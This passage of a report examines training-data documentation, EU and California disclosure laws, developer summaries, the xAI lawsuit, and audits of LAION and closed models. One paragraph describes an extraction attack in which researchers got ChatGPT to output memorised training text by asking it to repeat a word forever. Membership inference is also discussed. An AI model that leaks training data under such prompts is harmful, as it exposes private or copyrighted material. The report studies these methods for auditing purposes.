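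These formats help only if people fill them in. Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, found that 72 percent of the datasets on Hugging Face in July 2022 had no card or an empty one. They then read a random sample of 321 cards that had content. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025, first published in 2023), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets from four sites. Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *CroissantMiner*, examined whether papers about datasets contain the information needed for 30 Croissant fields. The table uses the 102 papers for which people checked the answers.

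| Study | Documents | Often present | Less often present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | 321 dataset cards | Description 68%, structure 67% | Creation 17%, considerations for use 9% |
| Rondina and colleagues | 100 download pages | Earlier uses 95%, licence 79% | Consent 5%, ethics review 1%, impact analysis 0% |
| Arda and colleagues | 102 papers | Collection method 100%, limitations 95% | Social impact 66%, sensitive information 30%, licence 24% |

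The consent figure covers only the 38 datasets about people, two of which had any information on consent. Like the documentation score in the Extended Data Brief, it measures whether the information is present, not whether the people consented.

The studies seem to disagree about licences because they looked in different places. A paper usually explains how its authors collected the data, while the licence is more often on the download page. Arda and colleagues counted a field as empty if the information was missing from the paper, even when it was on the dataset's card. An auditor who reads only the paper or only the card may report a gap that doesn't exist. The papers also came mostly from frequently downloaded datasets, which tend to have better documentation. Of a further 500 papers, which a language model read without human checking, 42 percent discussed social impact.

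*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analysed all 7,433 dataset cards that had content on Hugging Face in March 2023. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with a card, 86 percent had something in all five sections, compared with 7.9 percent of datasets with a card but no downloads. But even in the top 100, the section on considerations for use made up 2.1 percent of the text. A card can therefore count as complete with very little about bias or social impact.

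The design of the form also affects what people write. Rondina and colleagues found licence information for every dataset on the two sites whose standard records include it, but for only 48 percent of those on Hugging Face. A site could probably get more information about consent by adding a required field for it. None of the 30 Croissant fields that Arda and colleagues list is specifically about consent, so a developer can fill in all of them without mentioning consent.

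Software can reduce the work. Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems that use language models to extract the fields from a paper, and the best scored 0.71 out of 1. The systems often put correct information in the wrong field or left part of it out. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but no model can extract a fact that the paper doesn't contain. A guess would be worse than an empty field, because a reader might take it for a record of what happened.

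### Where checks could sit in a pipeline

Documentation that a team writes after a project depends on what people remember. Wang and colleagues recommend collecting the evidence as the pipeline runs. Each dataset would carry a declaration of its purpose, legal basis, retention period and sensitive attributes, and the software would block deployment of a model if a required check failed. They also recommend a named owner for each dimension of quality and a named legal contact for each project. The survey did not test whether these proposals work.

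The table shows how a team could apply the idea at five points.

| Point | What the team records | Who can stop the process | What software cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Source, date, licence, purpose and terms of consent | The dataset's owner, advised by the legal contact | Whether people understood what they agreed to |
| After filtering | How many records each rule removed, by group and source | The owner of representation | Whether a loss is justified |
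| Labelling | Instructions, every annotator's label, pay and working conditions | The head of labelling | Whether a disagreement is a mistake |
| Before training | Dataset version, results of earlier checks and known gaps | A reviewer who is not responsible for the delivery date | Whether the remaining gaps are acceptable |
| Withdrawal | Copies, derived data and models that used the record | Someone with authority to suspend a model | Whether deleting the record is enough |

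A developer of language models told Gopinath and colleagues that the company accepts only lawful content with a permissive licence or an explicit contract. The developer added that it is impossible to know which data is legal at that scale, and that this can paralyse the work. Software can reject a dataset with an empty licence field, but it can't verify a completed one. For data about people, the owner could use the questions in *Impact Matters!* (2026), an audit method for AI projects. These include whether the people were notified and how they can revoke their consent.

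For some data, such as the tobacco companies' records, it is too late to ask for consent. The owner must either reject the data or record that the team is using it without consent. The check should also cover experiments. One engineer admitted to Wang and Groth that the team might try a dataset of unclear origin "just to see if it helps". If it does help, removing it becomes much harder to justify to the business.

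Suppose a hospital has 10,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 of them from patients over 80, and a program deletes 500 blurred images, 300 of them from patients over 80. The hospital loses 5 percent of its images overall, but it loses 30 percent of those from patients over 80 and about 2 percent of the rest. A program can count these losses and halt the pipeline when they exceed a limit, but someone still has to set the limit and find out why the images are blurred. If frail patients are X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, the model will be given many similar images in use, and the hospital should probably keep them.

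Simple rules miss some labelling errors. An engineer working on self-driving cars told Gopinath and colleagues that a script could not detect a lane marking in the wrong place, and that there were too many labels for people to check. The engineer's team therefore trained a model on the labels and looked for examples with an unusually high loss, since a large difference between the model's answer and the label may mean that the label is wrong.

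Flagging the labels on which a model has a high loss finds many isolated mistakes, but the model was trained on the same kind of labels that it is used to check. If almost every annotator had labelled wheelchair users as cyclists, the model would have a low loss on the wrong labels and a high loss on the few correct ones. The team might then replace the correct labels with wrong ones. People should therefore check a random sample as well as the flagged labels. The head of labelling also needs to ask annotators about their working conditions, which can't be learned from the labels.

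Before training, the reviewer examines the whole dataset and considers what might be missing from it. In another example from Gopinath and colleagues, a team had data on 10,000 car crashes, but the most severe crashes destroy the equipment that records them. A team member estimated that the missing tenth of crashes included 95 percent of the fatal accidents. A program that examined only the 10,000 records would not find this gap. The team noticed it because someone knew how the equipment worked.

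One approval should not cover all later versions. A compliance specialist told Wang and Groth that after the legal team had approved a design, developers assumed they were "free to do whatever we want" until the next major review. Yet adding one data source or using a longer history can change the legal basis or the risk of unfairness. Software can detect changes to the dataset and require a new review, but reviewers who have to approve every tiny change will soon stop reading them carefully, so the team has to decide which changes need review.

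When a patient withdraws an X-ray, the hospital can easily delete the image file, but practitioners told Wang and Groth that traces of a deleted record remain in derived features, old training sets and intermediate files. The hospital can find these traces only if each processing step has kept the record's identifier. It can then automatically exclude the old dataset version from the next training run.

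Deleting the image does not change models already trained on it, so the hospital has to decide whether to retrain them, suspend them or wait for the next scheduled update. The choice depends on what the models could reveal and on what the hospital promised the patient. The log of identifiers is itself personal data, so the hospital also needs to decide who may see it and when to delete it.

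## What laws require and what outside audits can check

A hospital that tracks where each X-ray came from does so mainly for its own benefit, but the EU's AI Act will make some of this work compulsory for certain systems. The EU and California already require developers of generative models to publish a summary of their training data. Outsiders can check these summaries properly only if they can examine the data, which few developers allow.

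### Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10 applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many of the programs used in hiring, lending and medical devices. Developers must train, validate and test these systems on data that is relevant to the system's purpose, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), reprints the article in a guide for companies, with examples such as a smart insulin pump and a program for employee promotion. The duties fall mainly on the company that develops the system. A company that only uses the system must ensure that any input data it controls is relevant.

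Some of these words correspond to metrics, but none comes with a threshold.

| Wording | Available metrics | What Article 10 leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Share of required values that are present | Which values are required, and how many may be missing |
| Free of errors | Accuracy and label quality, if someone knows the right answers | How many errors are acceptable |
| Sufficiently representative | Several, for different senses of the word | Which sense applies, which groups to count and how many people are enough |
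| Relevant | A count of the items that an expert considers relevant | How the expert should decide |
| Appropriate statistical properties | No single metric | Which properties matter |

If the makers of an insulin pump have 98 percent of the glucose readings they need, and 97 percent of the readings they checked are accurate, they cannot tell from Article 10 whether that is good enough. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal required data to be "free of errors and complete" without qualification, which hardly any large dataset could satisfy. AESIA's summary also leaves out the article's qualification, so a company that read only the summary might think that one wrong reading broke the law. Wang and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, but does not explain how to measure this.

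The article requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data measures and represents. This requirement is useful even though it has no formula. If such a rule had applied to the American health programs that used patients' costs to measure their needs, the developers would have had to write that assumption down, and a reviewer could have questioned it.

Developers must also document where the data came from and, for personal data, the original reason for collecting it. A hospital would have to record that doctors took its X-rays for diagnosis. Article 10 does not require the hospital to record whether the patients agreed to the new use. That question falls under data protection law, which accepts grounds other than consent.

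None of this applies yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The promotion program would therefore have to comply about eight months before the insulin pump.

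European standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. Authorities presume that a company following a harmonised standard (one written to support an EU law) complies with the requirements the standard covers. When AESIA revised its guide in December 2025, the standards on dataset quality and bias management were still in development, and the guide listed them without numbers. CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024) connects Article 10 with existing standards, including ISO/IEC 5259-2, but it is an overview and sets no requirements.

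A standard could specify how to calculate and report each metric. Defining "sufficiently representative" for every product seems much harder, since an insulin pump needs data on pregnant women and a program for inspecting welds does not. Companies may well have to choose and justify their own thresholds, and auditors would then need to judge the reasons as well as the numbers.

### Two duties to publish

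The AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using an official template. According to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*, the template covers the types and sizes of data and lists sources such as public datasets, licensed private data and web-scraped content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls this a "common minimal baseline".

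The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It first used its new powers that month, when it asked leading developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

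California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their own websites, including for systems released since the start of 2022. The summary must cover 12 topics, which the newsletter Popular AI (2026) goes through in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* These include the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. Developers must also say whether and why they cleaned the data and whether they used synthetic data. The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, but not small companies or open models.

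One of the 12 topics is whether the datasets include personal information, but none is whether the people concerned agreed to its use. A developer can truthfully give the same answer whether its data contains a few home addresses or a million medical records.

AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. Popular AI reports that California would probably enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that its Justice Department has requested money to do so.

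### What developers have published

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduces what three companies wrote about training data in the documents accompanying their models. The table summarises those passages.

| Model | Sources other than users | Data from users | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Public internet, partners, human trainers and researchers | Information that users provide or generate | Not mentioned |
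| Mistral 3 Large | Public internet, licensed datasets, synthetic data | Users' input and the model's output from Mistral products | Not mentioned |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Public datasets, crawlers, licensed data, Google's workforce, synthetic data | Data from Google products and conversations with the model | Refers to terms of service, privacy policies and "user controls, where appropriate" |

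Google's passage comes closest to discussing consent, but it covers only Google's own users, and accepting terms of service is weak evidence of an informed choice. None of the passages includes a quantity or the name of a website. Open Future complains that the passages are far less detailed than the EU template.

Disclosures under the California law are also broad. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's disclosure lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. It covers OpenAI's systems as a group, so a reader cannot tell which data went into which model. According to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), it also does not show whether a copyright holder's work is included or whether private information was captured. The disclosure by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company,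 lists similarly broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material.

More companies adopted the EU template during 2026. In *EU AI Act Training Transparency*, Maynard counted 11 models from seven providers around the middle of the year. By enforcement day in August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had assessed 39 summaries but could not find another 20 that it believed the law required. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the lab describes finding some of the summaries almost by accident. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act. Some of the 20 may therefore exist, but a public summary that specialists can't find is of little use.

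Even a completed template may not show people whether a developer used their data. For web data, it requires a list of only the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content collected. A developer that collected text from a million domains could leave 900,000 of them off the list, probably including most personal blogs. Open Future acknowledges this limitation but still expects the summaries to improve public understanding of how developers build models.

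The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores developers on how much they disclose. Orr reports that the December 2025 edition found that the composition of training data is among the most opaque aspects of AI systems, particularly how developers acquire data and what its characteristics are. Because the index measures disclosure, a low score does not mean that the data is bad, and a company could score well by describing bad data in detail.

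Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare such policies to nutrition labels and distinguish three gaps. The information a law specifies may not serve the law's purpose, companies may not comply, and disclosure may not change anything even when companies do comply. The list of top domains illustrates the first gap, and the missing summaries illustrate the second. It is too early to judge the third in the EU because enforcement only began in August.

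### The developers' objections

xAI sued California in December 2025. The complaint, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argues that datasets are valuable because they are not public. xAI says that forcing it to reveal them would take its property in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compel it to speak in violation of the First. It also considers the law too vague.

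Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend enforcement while the case continues. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry" and found that the company had not shown it was likely to win. But he also wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026).

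Popular AI reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend enforcement for now, so the constitutional questions will remain open whatever the court decides. Developers still have to publish their summaries.

Much depends on how strictly the courts examine the law. xAI wants the strictest test, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. California argues that the summaries are factual information about a product, which states can more easily require companies to disclose. The Knight First Amendment Institute's brief, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), supports California's position. Legal experts cited in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* say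 a broad ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could also threaten other American transparency laws.

xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. California replies that the company has not identified a single trade secret it would have to publish. Open Future goes further and suggests that the major developers have little to hide because they all pretrain on more or less the same public data. This is plausible, but Open Future presents it as an inference, and outsiders can't confirm it without the very lists that companies withhold.

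The trade-secret argument is more convincing for how developers select and combine data than for a list of their sources. The Olmo 3 team trained many small models to find good proportions for its sources, and a competitor could copy those proportions without repeating the experiments. A list of sources would reveal much less of this work.

Copyright litigation has also encouraged secrecy about how companies create datasets and what they contain, according to Orr. A company that names a collection of pirated books in its training data, for example, gives the books' authors evidence to use in court. But one purpose of the EU summary is to help people enforce their rights.

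### Contents and reasons

Orr's main criticism applies even to a complete and honest list, which shows what is in a dataset but not why the developers included it, what they rejected or how anyone could have objected. In interviews for *The social construction of datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024), dataset creators described a messy process of building them. Orr argues that documentation later turns this process into a tidy story that makes the choices look inevitable.

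Orr gives the example of web crawlers, which several leading companies run themselves. The public does not know how these crawlers find pages or decide which to collect first. Orr cites earlier research that found these decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Two companies could therefore both report using "publicly available web data" but have very different collections.

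The filters described earlier support this argument. A summary that named Common Crawl as C4's source would be accurate, but readers would not learn that a word list had removed pages in some dialects far more often than pages in others. To contest that decision, they would need to know about the list and why the developers chose it.

Orr is a little too harsh on the existing laws, since California does require developers to say whether and why they cleaned or processed their data. But developers might be able to comply by answering "to improve quality", which would not show whether a filter removed broken pages or dialect. It would be more useful for them to state what the filter removed, which alternatives they tested and who approved the choice.

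Disclosing the reasons for selecting data without disclosing its contents would have a different weakness, because developers can give an attractive reason for a filter that does something else. Researchers found out what C4's word list removed by examining the excluded pages, not the list's stated purpose. Orr's proposal also conflicts with developers' interests more than a list of sources does, because the trade-secret argument is strongest for withholding the reasons for selecting data.

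### What auditors found in LAION

LAION, a German non-profit, published large datasets of image links and captions from the web. Developers used them to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. Because anyone could download the datasets, researchers didn't need LAION's permission to investigate them.

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, typed everyday words into a public search tool for LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million image-caption pairs. Many ordinary terms associated with women brought up pornographic images, and they also found depictions of rape and racist stereotypes. Searching is a good way to discover a problem, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

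In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score captions for hateful, targeted or aggressive language. The captions came from LAION-400M and a later English dataset of about two billion image-caption pairs. The "hate content rate", the share of captions scoring above a threshold, was nearly 12 percent higher in the larger dataset. They also found that filtering out images that looked unsafe did not remove all the harmful captions.

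A classifier's mistakes affect this comparison less than they would affect an estimate for one dataset, provided it makes them at the same rate in both. False alarms at an equal rate make the relative increase look smaller. Suppose the classifier flags 1 percent of captions in the first dataset and 1.12 percent in the second, an increase of 12 percent, and that false alarms account for about 0.5 percentage points in each. The share of correctly flagged captions then rises from 0.5 to 0.62 percent, an increase of 24 percent. But if the larger dataset contains a higher proportion of text that the classifier wrongly flags, some of the measured increase may not be real.

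In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023), at the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched LAION-5B for images of child sexual abuse. Thiel first used PhotoDNA, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, to check entries that LAION's own software had rated as probably unsafe. Thiel then found other candidates by searching for similar images and using further classifiers. Child protection specialists verified matches where they could, so Thiel did not have to view the images.

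The study identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside specialists confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and the databases contain only images that someone has already reported. LAION withdrew its datasets in December 2023. In August 2024 it released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations and the Stanford team.

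This audit would not have worked with a random sample. LAION-5B has about 5.85 billion entries, so about one entry in 1.8 million was a suspected image. A random sample of 10,000 entries would have had roughly a 0.55 percent chance of including one. To find very rare but very harmful material, an auditor has to search the whole dataset or know where to look.

LAION could correct its own dataset but not the copies other people had downloaded or the models developers had already trained on it. Still, the open release allowed outsiders to find the abuse images and other users to check their own copies. If a company had kept the same dataset private, nobody outside the company would have known that it contained those images.

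### What tests of a closed model can show

When developers keep their data secret, outsiders can only test the finished model. The strongest evidence of what the data contained is a long passage of exact text that the model is very unlikely to have produced by chance. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while, it sometimes output text from its training data instead. They spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct examples.

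The researchers confirmed that the text was memorised by comparing it with a huge collection of public web text, so their test of a closed model depended on open data. They could not have recognised memorised text that was missing from the collection. The method also can't prove that something is absent from the training data, because models don't reproduce most of what they learn from.

Another approach, membership inference, estimates whether a particular document was in the training data, for example from how well the model predicts the document's words. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested several such methods on models whose training data was public. In most cases, the methods did barely better than guessing.

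Suppose a test flags 55 percent of the documents that were in the training data and 45 percent of those that were not. If an author thought there was a 50 percent chance that a developer had used their essay, a positive result would raise that probability only to 55 percent. A newspaper with 1,000 articles could learn much more. The test would flag about 550 of them if the developer had used them all and about 450 if it had used none, a difference far larger than chance would normally produce if the results were independent.

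But the newspaper would have to know the rate for articles that were certainly not in the data. It could use articles published after the model was trained, but these cover different events and use new names, so the test might detect an article's age rather than whether the developer trained on it.

Tests of behaviour are better at revealing harm than its cause. If a model performs badly on questions in a dialect, auditors can establish that people who use the dialect are getting worse answers. The cause may be a filter, wrong labels, harder questions or later training, and auditors can't separate these without seeing the data or training other models. Testing the model also can't establish whether people consented to the use of their data, as the two identical X-ray files showed.

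For someone a system treats unfairly, a test of the system's behaviour may matter more than an audit of its data, because even a very well documented dataset can produce a bad model. The two kinds of audit check different things, so a regulator investigating a high-risk system would usually want both.

### Does scrutiny punish openness?

Most of the data audits described in this report examined public datasets, such as C4, CommonPool and LAION, so people know far more about the faults of these datasets than about those of private ones, which may be worse. A developer who has seen auditors expose the faults in LAION's data may conclude that it is safer not to publish its own.

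The early EU summaries give this worry some support. Maynard's list included the Swiss model Apertus, the Polish model Bielik and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, three open projects with far fewer resources than the largest companies. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not yet filed a summary using the template, although the Dublin researchers had found pages from Anthropic and Mistral by August. A disclosure law can reduce the unfairness only if authorities enforce it against companies that publish nothing as well as those whose summaries are easy to criticise.

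Critics should not have to ignore abuse images just because a non-profit was open enough to publish the links. But they can first report a problem privately and give the maintainers time to fix it, as security researchers do. Regulators could treat companies that fix faults promptly more leniently than companies that hide them.

The main proposal for data that companies have good reasons to keep private is to give auditors confidential access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need to do more than query a model. They recommend access to its internal workings and to information about its development, including data, with technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks. An auditor might work on a company's premises and take away only the results.

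Several checks used on open data would work under such an arrangement. A program could compare every image with a database of known abuse images and give the auditor only the number of matches. It could also measure how much text in each dialect a filter removed. The auditor would have to choose the samples and tests, because a company that chose them could avoid its worst data.

The auditor would also need evidence that the dataset the company provided was the one used to train the model. A company could publish a hash of its training files when training begins, and the auditor could later confirm that the files had not changed. A matching hash would not prove that the model was trained on those files and nothing else, so the auditor would still need to examine the training records.

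If an auditor's access to the data is confidential, the public has to trust the auditor, which is difficult when the company chooses and pays the auditor. Publishing the methods and main results would help, as would letting a regulator appoint the auditor. An illustrator still could not search the data for their own drawing unless the auditor also ran a service that answered such requests.
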